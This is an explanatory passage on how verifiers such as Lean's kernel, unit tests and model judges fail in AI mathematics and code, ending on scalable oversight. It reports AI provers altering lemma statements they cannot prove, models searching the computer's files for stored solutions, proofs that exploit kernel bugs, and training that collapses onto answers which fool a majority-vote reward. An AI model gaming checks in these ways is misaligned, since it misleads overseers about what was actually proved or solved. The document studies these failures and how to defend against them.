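Suppose a problem asks for the set of real solutions to x² − x − 2 = 0, and a system answers {x ∈ ℝ | x² − x − 2 = 0}. Lean accepts this answer because the two sets are the same by definition, but a teacher would want {−1, 2}. No formal rule separates the two replies in general, because what counts as an answer depends on the question. "The prime numbers" is a good answer to some problems, but not to one that asks which numbers have exactly two divisors.

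One way to avoid this is to put the correct answer in the statement, but then the prover has less to do. In Problem 2 of the 2024 Olympiad, the task is to find all pairs (a, b) of positive integers with a certain property, and the only one is (1, 1). In *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a thread Wieser started in 2025, Oliver Tacmon noticed that AlphaProof's formal proof confirms this answer but doesn't show how anyone would find it. The answer came from Gemini's list of guesses, as described earlier, but someone who saw only the Lean file couldn't tell whether the prover, another program or a person had found it.

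Joseph Myers, one of the two judges of AlphaProof's solutions, recommends "standard mode" in *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, on the package index Reservoir. In this mode, the prover has to determine whatever the human contestants had to, while in easy mode the statement gives the answer away. The choice can affect a whole contest, because all five non-geometry problems of the 2025 Olympiad ask for an answer (Myers 2025, *IMO 2025 problem statements*). In standard mode, someone still has to judge whether the submitted answer actually answers the question.

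Moalla and colleagues met the same problem with open conjectures and didn't count restated questions as solutions. Where possible, they fixed the conjectured answer in advance or required the submitted one to meet further conditions. They dropped targets where these changes would have removed the mathematical question. One problem in quantum information is to find the largest number of mutually unbiased bases, which are measurements chosen so that the result of one reveals nothing about the others. The repaired target is the definite conjecture that the maximum in dimension six is three.

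### Two Erdős problems

Even a perfect translation can fail to capture the intended problem if the original wording was loose. In Erdős Problem 124, we choose several bases d, each at least 3, such that the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these bases, with each power of each base used at most once.

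In late 2025, Harmonic's prover Aristotle proved a version in Lean that counts 1 as a power of every base. That version has a short proof. In increasing order, the powers of 3, 4 and 7, for example, are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. For any power x in the list, the powers of each base d below x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Since the values of 1/(d − 1) for all the bases add up to at least 1, the powers below x add up to at least x − 1 in total. If the powers before x in the list add up to S, then x is at most S + 1. So if every whole number up to S is a sum of some of those earlier powers, including x extends this to every whole number up to S + x. Repeating this step along the list shows that every whole number is a sum of powers from the list, each used at most once.

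Aristotle's proof was valid, but it settled an easier question than the one mathematicians had been unable to solve. The harder version leaves out the 1s, which makes this argument fail at the first step.

In Problem 728, Erdős asked how large k = a + b − n can be if a!·b! divides n!·k!. Sothanaphan (2026) explains in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* that the question has easy solutions unless one adds a restriction. If a = n, then k = b, both products are n!·b!, and k can be as large as we like. Erdős can't have meant to allow this, but it's unclear from his wording which restriction he intended.

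Kevin Barreto obtained the proof with GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle. It excludes these solutions by requiring a and b to lie between εn and (1 − ε)n for some small ε. For any constants C₁ < C₂, it shows that infinitely many solutions have k between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. Lean checked this theorem, but people had to decide that it answered the question. Sothanaphan calls this the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system working autonomously. Terence Tao observed that the argument also works for much larger k, up to about exp(c√(log n)) for some small constant c, so the theorem does not settle how large k can be.

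### Why more search makes this worse

A prover that tries many formal statements will tend to settle those that misstate the intended conjecture first. A misstated version may be false and have a small counterexample, or be trivial and have a one-line proof, while experts may have failed for decades to settle the intended conjecture.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 open conjectures, of which 950 are faithful to their sources and 50 are faulty. A prover settles 19 of the faithful ones (2%) and 40 of the faulty ones. Lean accepts all 59 results, but about two-thirds of them are about the wrong statement, even though 95% of the collection was faithful. The 2% rate is close to the actual rates on open problems in the previous section. The share of faulty statements is invented, but the effect doesn't depend on the exact number.

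Drawing more samples makes a prover more likely to find a proof if one exists, but it doesn't correct a wrong statement, because every attempt is at the same statement. If that statement isn't the intended theorem, pass@k still rises towards 1, but it measures success on the wrong theorem. Allowing disproofs, as h1 does, makes a false statement even easier to settle.

An error in a problem's statement can also make it unsolvable. After PutnamBench's maintainers corrected the 2013 problem that h1 missed in its first run, h1 proved it in seven of eight attempts. The maintainers have also fixed several other faulty statements that Hubert and colleagues found. Scores on older versions of a benchmark therefore partly reflect errors in its problem statements.

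### How accurate automatic translation is

Before the 2024 Olympiad, Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof's translator on 50 Olympiad problems and 50 Putnam problems. The system produced one formal statement per problem, and a panel of about three Lean experts judged whether each was correct.

| Problems | Correct translations |
|---|---|
| Olympiad, all 50 | 60% |
| Olympiad, algebra | 81.3% |
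| Olympiad, number theory | 76.9% |
| Olympiad, combinatorics | 33.3% |
| Putnam, all 50 | 64% |
| Putnam, number theory | 72.7% |
| Putnam, algebra | 61.9% |
| Putnam, geometry | 54.6% |

The percentages fit 13 correct out of 16 in algebra, 10 out of 13 in number theory and 7 out of 21 in combinatorics. With so few problems, a true overall accuracy anywhere from about 46% to 72% is consistent with the Olympiad result. The errors remained even after the system had taken a vote among several translations, checked their syntax, translated them back into ordinary language, and used AlphaProof to briefly try to prove or disprove them.

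Combinatorics is probably harder to formalize because its problems often describe a game or procedure that Mathlib doesn't define, while an algebra problem may need only an equation and a few conditions. Experts also struggle to formalize games. Myers (2025) pointed out in *formal-imo (discussion)* that the entry for a 2012 Olympiad problem about a guessing game with a liar had `sorry` in place of the statement.

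These figures come from a model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and current models probably translate better. Translation errors do little harm in training, but a user who wants to know whether a particular theorem is true needs it to be translated correctly.

### Checking that a statement is faithful

No ordinary checker can determine exactly whether a Lean statement is faithful to its intended meaning, because that meaning isn't stated formally. A program can compare two Lean statements, but if someone had already written the intended meaning in Lean, no translation would be needed.

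Some problems do have a trusted formal version, and Hubert and colleagues used these to improve their translator. The translator produced new translations, and a version of AlphaProof with a small compute budget tried to prove each one equivalent to the trusted version. They added the translations that were proved equivalent to the training set, which grew from about 7,000 to about 70,000 examples over several rounds.

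Logical equivalence is a weak test of a translation because any two theorems are equivalent. A prover that can prove both can derive each from the other by simply proving it directly. Under this test, 2 + 2 = 4 is a correct translation of Fermat's Last Theorem. Limiting the prover's compute helps, because it can usually connect two versions of the same claim much more easily than it can prove a hard theorem outright. But a trivial translation of an easy exercise could still pass, and a correct translation could fail because the weak prover can't prove the equivalence.

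Trying to disprove a formal statement is a good way to find a mistake that has made it false. This exposed the mistake in the Poincaré case, because nobody expected a short disproof of a famous conjecture. It can't catch a mistake that leaves the statement true but too easy, or one that makes the hypotheses contradictory, since any conclusion then follows. A better test for contradictory hypotheses is to construct an example that satisfies all of them, or to try to prove a contradiction from them. A surprisingly quick proof is also a warning sign, but some neglected problems really are easy.

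A person still has to read the statement and every definition it depends on. A large project can contain thousands of definitions and lemmas, but most of them affect only the proof. Yanahama and Sannai wrote a program, Lean Compass, that finds the ones that can change a theorem's meaning. It starts from the theorem's statement and follows everything the statement mentions, including the contents of each definition it reaches. It skips the proofs of any theorems it reaches, since Lean has already checked them.

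For a theorem about Brownian motion, the method reduced the list of items to review from 227 to 14. The average reduction was between 94% and 99% in three projects that were mostly proofs, but only 27.3% in a cryptography project that was mostly definitions. The method assumes that Lean's standard library and Mathlib are correct. The number of items also doesn't measure reading time, since one subtle definition may take longer to review than a dozen simple ones.

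An AI agent that can't prove a lemma during a long project may also alter the lemma's statement, and later proofs then depend on the altered version. In *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a separate reviewing agent compares three forms of each target theorem before any proving starts: the statement that people supplied, the version in ordinary mathematical notation stored with the project, and the Lean statement. The reviewing agent can report a mismatch but can't edit the file, so it can't remove the mismatch by changing a statement.

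The system used this arrangement to formalize seven theorems about four Erdős problems, proving 258 lemmas and theorems in all. The completed proofs are strong evidence that the method keeps long projects consistent, but weaker evidence that the formal statements match the intended ones, because the reviewer is a language model and can misread a statement.

### Placeholders and added axioms

Even if the statement is right, a Lean proof depends on the axioms it uses. Lean has three standard axioms. One treats equivalent propositions as equal, one is a form of the axiom of choice, and one concerns quotients, which group equivalent objects together. If the proof uses any other axiom, it establishes the theorem only if that axiom holds.

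The placeholder `sorry` also relies on an axiom, as Lean's documentation explains. Lean warns about `sorry` in the file where it appears, but a theorem that depends on an unfinished lemma in another file still gets the double check mark that Lean's editor shows beside a proved theorem. A user can catch this by having Lean list every axiom the theorem depends on.

The list also shows whether a proof relies on native evaluation, in which Lean compiles a calculation to machine code, runs it, and accepts the result without checking it in the kernel. This is much faster than doing the calculation in the kernel, but the proof then depends on the whole compiler being correct. Moalla and colleagues rejected such proofs. When they applied the same standard to AxProverBase, the loop they had compared with h1, they rejected 35 of its previously accepted proofs over nine runs.

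The checks a proof needs depend on where it came from. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones that try to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group. This is sensible even if the model has no bad intentions, because a search that keeps whatever Lean accepts will also keep a proof that exploits a bug. Moalla and colleagues saw models use Lean to look through the computer's files during some attempts, and had to tell them there was no stored solution to find.

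The manual describes a series of increasingly strict checks.

| Check | What it catches | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Double check mark in the editor | Gaps and errors in this theorem's own proof | Imported files, including their axioms |
| List of axioms | `sorry` anywhere behind the theorem, custom axioms, native evaluation | That the authors of the imported files are honest |
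| lean4checker, which runs the stored proofs through the kernel again | Declarations that bypassed the kernel | That the stored files are well-formed and nobody has changed how Lean reads the statement |
| Comparator with an independent kernel | Altered statements, hostile code, bugs in only one kernel | The trusted copy of the statement, the sandbox, Lean's logic, and that the kernels don't all fail together |

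Comparator starts from a copy of the statement that the user wrote in a safe environment. It builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, where hostile code can't reach the rest of the computer, then checks the exported proof outside the sandbox. SafeVerify, the program that h1 uses, makes similar comparisons but takes files that Lean has already compiled, so the user has to isolate the compilation. Moalla and colleagues compiled the original statement where the prover couldn't reach it, and compiled each submission separately without network access. They chose SafeVerify partly because it accepts disproofs.

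In a May 2025 discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) argued that a tool of this kind should be reasonably safe to use on AI-generated proofs and proof bounties, and that people should treat its failures as seriously as kernel bugs.

### Faults in the checker itself

A kernel is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement, and Lean's kernel has not always been sound. *Lean4Lean* (2024) explains that such bugs are rare and hard to find by testing because they tend to occur in cases the developer never thought of. The paper describes a second version of the kernel, written in Lean, and a project to prove that it is correct. According to Carneiro's later version of the paper, this work had already uncovered one soundness bug, which has since been fixed.

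Two more kernel bugs became public in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced the fix on 22 July. A hostile program could use it to make the kernel accept anything, but only by running in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks were already possible. The bug did not affect Comparator.

The second was more serious. Ramana Kumar published what looked like a refutation of the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if we keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that both Lean and nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, accepted the proof, although it was wrong. Lean's kernel had skipped a check on an unusual kind of definition, and this time comparator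 was affected too. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced the fix on 28 July.

Nanoda had an unrelated bug, and Kumar's proof exploited both. A second kernel therefore gives more protection against accidents than against deliberate attacks. If two kernels each independently accepted one bad proof in a million, only one bad proof in a trillion would pass both. But someone who knows a fault in each can write a single proof that passes both every time.

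Kernels also vary in how independent they are of one another. According to Lean Kernel Arena's page on lean4lean, that kernel derives directly from the official one and probably shares some of its bugs. The Arena runs many kernels on a public set of tests, and its maintainers particularly want more proofs that a kernel should reject.

Neither July fault is likely to have affected ordinary mathematics, because both required a program written for the purpose. According to the account quoted in *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the second fault was an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's logic, and Lean's normal front end catches the malformed definition behind it. An AI prover that can write arbitrary programs inside Lean and makes millions of attempts is more likely to trigger such a fault than a person writing proofs in the usual way, so it makes sense to restrict what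 the prover can write.

Faults outside the kernel can also mislead users. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) showed a very short bogus proof of the theorem with Lean's check marks beside it. The security company found the fault, in a basic text-handling function, while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. It affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. After a fix like this, anyone relying on an important proof should recheck the stored file with the new version, which usually takes little effort.

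## Search and training when the verifier can be wrong

Lean's kernel very rarely makes mistakes, but most tasks have no checker that reliable. Developers instead rely on unit tests, a vote among a model's own answers, or a language model acting as a judge, all of which regularly accept wrong answers. These false acceptances harm search far out of proportion to their frequency.

### What a 1% error rate does to search

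Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is correct, and a verifier accepts every correct attempt but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, it accepts the 100 correct ones and 999 wrong ones, so an accepted attempt is correct about 9% of the time, compared with 100% for an exact checker. Making more attempts doesn't raise the 9%, because the numbers of correct and wrong accepted attempts grow in the same proportion.

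Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the general formula. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, τ the share of correct attempts that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. An attempt is correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If a system makes N independent attempts and submits one of the accepted ones at random, its answer is correct with probability

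S_N = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate, which approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor, a/s, doesn't depend on N, and the product can't exceed it. The table applies the formula to the example.

| Attempts | Correct answer, exact checker | Correct answer, 1% false acceptance | Wrong answer, 1% false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
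| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.1% | 60.8% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 9.1% | 90.9% |

With ten attempts, both verifiers lead to about the same number of correct answers, so a small trial that counts only successes won't reveal the ceiling.

False rejections are less serious than false acceptances. If a verifier rejects half of the correct attempts but never accepts a wrong one, the system needs twice as many attempts, but everything it submits is still correct. False rejections matter more when the system has few attempts. In Iyengar's data on AI agents that repair software, agents with one attempt per issue resolved 32.5% of the issues, but only 25.1% when a model scored each repair and blocked those below 0.5.

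The tolerable error rate depends on how hard the problem is. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the verifier can accept only about one wrong answer in 100,000 for 99% of accepted answers to be correct. If one attempt in a million succeeds, it can accept only about one in 100 million. An unreliable verifier therefore does worst on problems with low success rates, where large-scale sampling is most useful.

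### Programs that pass incomplete tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling for computer programs on HumanEval, the 164 problems from the original Codex tests, and MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks. They used the original unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to check whether accepted programs were correct. One faulty program, meant to pick out the positive numbers in a list, converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

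Programs that passed the tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For several of these models, a program that passed was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so no amount of sampling against those tests could raise their accuracy to GPT-4o's.

Stroebl and colleagues also gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong but accepted program a penalty. With a penalty of 4, submitting accepted programs has a positive expected value only if more than 80% of them are correct. The best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even with no penalty for computation. More attempts did harm because the problems differ in difficulty. The models solved the easy ones within a few attempts, and on those that remained, an accepted program was more likely to be wrong.

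These models are old, and people wrote the tests. In Iyengar's later analysis of the same data, the tests accept a larger share of wrong programs as models improve, from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of the 2024 result, but the two papers use "false positive rate" for different quantities, which can move in opposite directions. For example, if a weak model writes 10% of its programs correctly and 2% of its wrong ones pass, about 15% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model writes 90% correctly and 30% of its wrong ones pass, only about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong.

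A verifier's error rate therefore has to be measured again whenever the generator changes. Verifiers that give scores can also be adjusted by changing the passing score, which is not possible with a fixed set of pass-or-fail tests. With a fixed passing score, 16 of 19 reward models let through more wrong mathematics answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar reset the passing score for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 let through more wrong answers from the larger model.

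### Asking again, or asking other verifiers

Checking each answer several times helps less when the verifier repeats its mistakes. In the example above, three independent checks would let through one in a million wrong answers, and 99.9% of the accepted answers would be correct. But if a tenth of the wrong answers that pass one check would pass any number of them, 0.1% of wrong answers would always get through, and at most about 50% of the accepted answers would be correct, however many checks were run.

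Language-model judges share many of their mistakes. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight models on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A third of these answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one judge's verdict with a majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, and of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%. Extra votes lower the ceiling on accuracy when they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones, as they did here, though the proportion of correct final answers hardly changed.

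On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less. Nine judge calls cut false acceptances by a quarter and raised the share of correct final answers by 4.8 percentage points with 64 samples per question. Finding this out required a set of answers already marked right or wrong, so Iyengar recommends a small labelled trial before deciding how to divide a budget between sampling and checking.

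Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined up to 33 reward models and judges in a system called Weaver, which gives more weight to the accurate ones. If the verifiers' mistakes are independent, Bayes' rule gives the chance that an answer is correct:

P(correct | all verdicts) ∝ P(correct) × P(verdict 1 | correct) × … × P(verdict m | correct).

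With enough marked answers, anyone could measure how often each verifier accepts a correct answer. Weaver estimates these rates mostly from how often the verifiers agree. Let P be the share of all answers that are correct. If two verifiers accept correct answers at rates α₁ and α₂ and wrong ones at rates β₁ and β₂, they both accept an answer with probability

α₁α₂P + β₁β₂(1 − P).

Weaver measures how often each pair of judges agrees, estimates P from a labelled 1% of the questions, and chooses the rates that best fit all the pairs. Its weak point is that it assumes the judges are independent. Two judges that both favour long answers will often agree, and the method would tend to count their shared bias as accuracy.

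In its developers' tests, Weaver averaged 87.7% on reasoning and mathematics tasks when choosing among answers from Llama 3.3 70B, about level with a single answer from OpenAI's stronger o3-mini. The developers then trained a model of only 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined score. The small model kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for checking by up to 99.97%.

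Iyengar's results with the same scores are mixed. Picking the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86% to 93% on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA it gave about 43%, less than the 46% to 49% from a single call to one judge.

### Measuring the accuracy gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the accuracy gap into a number. For a generator G and a verifier V,

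gap(G, V) = J(G filtered by V) − J(G),

where J is the average quality of the answers. When answers are simply right or wrong and the verifier accepts or rejects them, the gap on a single question is a/s − p in the notation above.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. It accepts 54% of its answers, and 36% of its answers are both accepted and correct. Filtering therefore raises accuracy from 40% to 36/54, or 67%, a gap of 27 percentage points. Accepting answers by coin toss would keep half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, leaving accuracy at 40% and the gap at zero.

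The share of right verdicts is a misleading measure. The verifier at the start of this section gives the right verdict 99% of the time, but its gap is only 9 points because nearly all the answers it checks are wrong. The verifier in the previous example is right only 78% of the time, but its gap is three times as large.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues use almost the same name for a different quantity, which is coverage minus the share of questions on which the system picks a correct answer. A better verifier narrows this gap but widens the one that Song and colleagues measure.

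Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from open models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had models grade them. On mathematics questions, medium and large models had a positive gap as long as they reasoned before grading. The smallest models had almost none, though they solved some of the questions. When one model graded another's answers, the gap grew with a stronger verifier and shrank with a stronger generator.

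Checking a completed Sudoku grid is far easier than filling one in, so complexity theory would suggest a large generator–verifier gap even on small puzzles. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model had such a gap, solving 8.8% of the puzzles and gaining 17 points from filtering. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 2.1% and gained nothing. An easy check helps only if the verifier can carry it out, and the smaller models apparently couldn't.

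The gap on trivia questions was below one percentage point for every Qwen-2 model. Song and colleagues' explanation is that a model either learned the fact or didn't, and rereading its answer gives it no new information.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce it before they lost the ability to recognise it. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on real events. They could often confirm a basketball score or a share price that they couldn't recall, especially when the event had received moderate coverage.

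The two results are compatible because Davidson and colleagues gave the model the right answer and a plausible wrong one, while Song and colleagues asked it to judge only its own answers. A model cannot recognise the right answer among its own if it never produces it. In that case, the ability to recognise the answer helps search only if another source, such as a different model or a database, proposes it.

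Davidson and colleagues also found that after further training replaced a fact with a newer version, the models gave only the new answer to an open question but accepted both the new and old answers when asked to verify them. This error would be hard to notice from the models' answers to open questions alone. Such a verifier would accept outdated answers from any generator that still proposed them.

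### Training a generator towards the verifier's mistakes

Unlike sampling, training changes the generator. In the idealised version of expert iteration described earlier, the model learns to reproduce the accepted attempts in the proportions in which they occurred. With 1% false acceptance and one correct attempt in 1,000, a single round raises the model's accuracy from 0.1% to 9%, but the verifier now accepts everything the model writes. Its false acceptance rate on the model's answers has risen from 1% to 100%, so further rounds can't filter out the remaining errors.

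Systematic errors make this worse. A trick that fools the verifier on one problem may work on many others, so training can reinforce it even on problems the model would otherwise have learned to solve. This danger, noted earlier for AlphaProof's variants, applies to any set of problems. Training can also find tricks that were too rare to appear in the initial measurement of the verifier's error rate.

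Song and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on answers that the same models had approved. The accuracy gap fell almost to zero after two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. Pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, the sharpening pattern described earlier. The researchers suggest that the models failed to recognise some of their rare correct answers and converged on wrong ones.

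Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) followed such a process for much longer in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. Their 7-billion-parameter model answered each mathematics question 32 times, and they rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. Zuo and colleagues' voting method uses the same reward, but in most of their own experiments Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained the model on thousands of questions and tested it on others.

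On two of the three training sets, the model's best scores on new competition problems matched those of a model trained with the correct answers. On the third and hardest, a set of about 17,400 problems called DAPO, accuracy kept pace with ordinary training for roughly the first 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

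The training reward measured agreement with the majority answer, so 32 identical answers received the maximum reward. The reward peaked just as accuracy fell, so the researchers could not have detected the collapse from the reward alone. In formal proof, Lean would reject the equivalent trick because a proof has to match its own statement.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent the collapse or delay it:

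- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. One percent of DAPO was enough.
- They took the majority answers once, from the original model, and left them unchanged during training.
- They trained only on the third of the problems where the original model's answers agreed most often.

The first remedy restores a reliable check on a small scale. The other two work without one, and they support the view that agreement is useful evidence if it isn't optimised too hard. The experiments used one model and questions with short answers, so they don't show how long the remedies would keep working for a stronger model or a less well-defined task.

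### Proofs in prose

The evidence so far suggests that a system needs an exact checker to benefit from very large amounts of search. The strongest counterexample is proofs written in ordinary language. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. According to the announcement, quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), the model worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind's Deep Think also reached gold-medal level in 2025.

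People still did the final checking. OpenAI hired former Olympiad medallists, and three of them graded each proof and had to agree on the score. By their own account in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, two of the three researchers on the core team couldn't have graded the proofs themselves. The team credited the result to reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify, much longer thinking, and many parallel attempts. They avoided Lean because they wanted methods that would also work where formal proof isn't available. On the sixth problem, the model used a lot of computation and then reported that it had no answer. This is encouraging because the graders would have had to catch an invented proof. But OpenAI did not explain how it scored proofs during training, so outsiders can't judge how reliable its verifier was.

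*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable system in much more detail. The researchers began with 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor gaps, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. The researchers then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its score. The verifier received a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the mathematicians' score and s′ is the verifier's prediction.

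The verifier could still earn this reward on a flawed proof if it predicted the right score but cited faults that didn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second verifier on further expert ratings to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. When they added its ratings to the reward, the average quality of the fault reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the second verifier itself measured this improvement.

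The generator writes a proof and then grades it. For output in the required format, its reward is

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own grade) × (quality of its fault report).

If the fault report is perfect, a correct proof that the generator grades honestly earns a reward of 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the generator admits it is worthless, and nothing if the generator claims it is correct. The generator therefore gains by admitting failure, and gains more by repairing the faults it finds.

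As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training data. The researchers had the verifier examine each new proof many times and had the model check any faults the verifier reported. A proof with a confirmed fault got the lower score, and a proof got a 1 if repeated checks confirmed no faults. The researchers sent doubtful cases to experts or dropped them from the data. In the last two rounds, this procedure completely replaced human scoring.

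To solve the hardest problems, the system began with 64 proofs and examined each one 64 times. It then rewrote the best proofs to address the reported faults. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 examinations, up to a limit of 16 times. Human experts graded the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

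These results show that a system can reach this level without an exact checker at any stage. But mathematicians supplied the first scores, rated the fault reports and graded the results, so human judgment may still be necessary. They did this on competition problems, where a correct solution is already known and fits on a few pages.

Evidence on false acceptance is also limited. Shao and colleagues report that the proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 examinations and that the model usually found the real faults in its unsuccessful proofs. This is a good record, but it covers only 24 competition problems. If each examination independently missed a fault half the time, the chance of all 64 missing it would be negligible. But the same model performs all 64, so a fault it can't recognise would pass every time. On an open problem, where most candidate proofs are wrong, even a few such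 faults could make most of the accepted proofs wrong.

By 2026 some mathematicians were combining prose and Lean by having a second system translate a model's prose argument into Lean, as with several of the Erdős problems described earlier. If the formal statement is the intended one, the prose model can be as unreliable as any other generator, because Lean will reject a false step.

### Which tasks are easy to train on

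Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes as a general rule that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions that make a task verifiable: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict correlates closely with the solution's actual quality, and solutions can be ranked from better to worse. The table applies these conditions to four tasks.

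| Condition | Formal proof | Code with tests | Proof in prose | Research advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on what is good | Yes, for a given formal statement | Mostly, if the specification is clear | Usually, among experts | Often not |
| Fast checking | Usually seconds | Usually seconds | Hours for an expert, less for a model | Months or years, if the test is whether the advice worked |
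| Many checks at once | Yes | Yes | Only with a model as verifier | Only with a model as verifier |
| Verdict tracks quality | Almost perfectly | As well as the tests cover the task | Fairly well for competition problems | Poorly |
| Graded reward | No | Partly, by the share of tests passed | Roughly, by marks | Only through people's opinions |

Formal proof meets the first four conditions better than almost any other task, but it fails the fifth, a continuous reward, because Lean rejects a proof that lacks one line just as it rejects nonsense. Wei notes that averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples gives a continuous reward. This works for comparing two versions of a model, but it doesn't help with a theorem on which every attempt fails, because the average is still zero.

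Many of the methods in earlier sections make up for the lack of a strict test of progress towards a proof. They include value estimates, easier variants, subgoals and the rankings of unfinished sketches in AlphaProof Nexus. Some of these guides are unreliable verifiers and would be dangerous as the final check. In a theorem prover, a bad ranking only wastes computation, because Lean still checks the finished proof. Developers in other fields could do the same wherever the final result has a strict test, even if progress towards it doesn't.

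Wei's example of a hard-to-verify task is proposing a new diet. Anyone can do it in a sentence, but testing the diet would take years. Research advice has the same problem. "Try a different control group" takes a moment to write, and its value may depend on an experiment that nobody will run twice. A developer could instead train on researchers' ratings, which are quick to collect. But the model would then learn to give advice that researchers rate highly, and a plausible suggestion can get a high rating even if it fails a year later.

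The conditions are a useful checklist, but the evidence for the rule is weaker than it looks. Wei points out that AI has solved most benchmarks and that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to verify. He adds that benchmarks that don't meet the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains few hard-to-verify tasks that could support or contradict the rule. DeepSeekMath-V2 is a partial exception, since proofs in prose were hard to verify automatically until its developers trained a verifier for them. Wei would probably count this as making the task more verifiable, which he says research can do.

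Easy verification also isn't sufficient, as the factoring example in the first section shows. Wei allows for this by limiting his prediction to tasks that are "possible to solve".

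## Whether the gap can support oversight of AI systems

People increasingly rely on AI systems for work they couldn't do themselves. Researchers use the name scalable oversight for methods that let people, or weaker AI systems, supervise stronger ones. Most of these methods depend on some kind of generator–verifier gap, because an overseer who couldn't have produced a piece of work may still be able to judge it. The argument has four premises:

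1. Judging the work is easier than producing it.
2. The overseer can say what is wanted.
3. The check covers everything that matters.
4. The producer can't influence the check.

If all four hold, a weaker overseer can safely use a stronger system.

Formal proof comes close to meeting all four when the only question is whether a theorem holds. Lean can take seconds to check a proof that took chip-days to find. The formal statement specifies what the user wants, unless it was misformalized, and the kernel checks every step of the argument. If the user prevents the prover from altering the statement or the checker, the prover can affect the verdict only by submitting a valid proof or by exploiting a bug like those of July 2026.

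In most other work, premise 2 fails first. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, but nobody has a complete description of a good research plan, or even of a good spreadsheet program. An overseer can still judge such work by looking at it, but the argument then depends much more on whether judging the work is easier than producing it and on whether the producer can mislead the judge.

### Leike's case and Wentworth's objection

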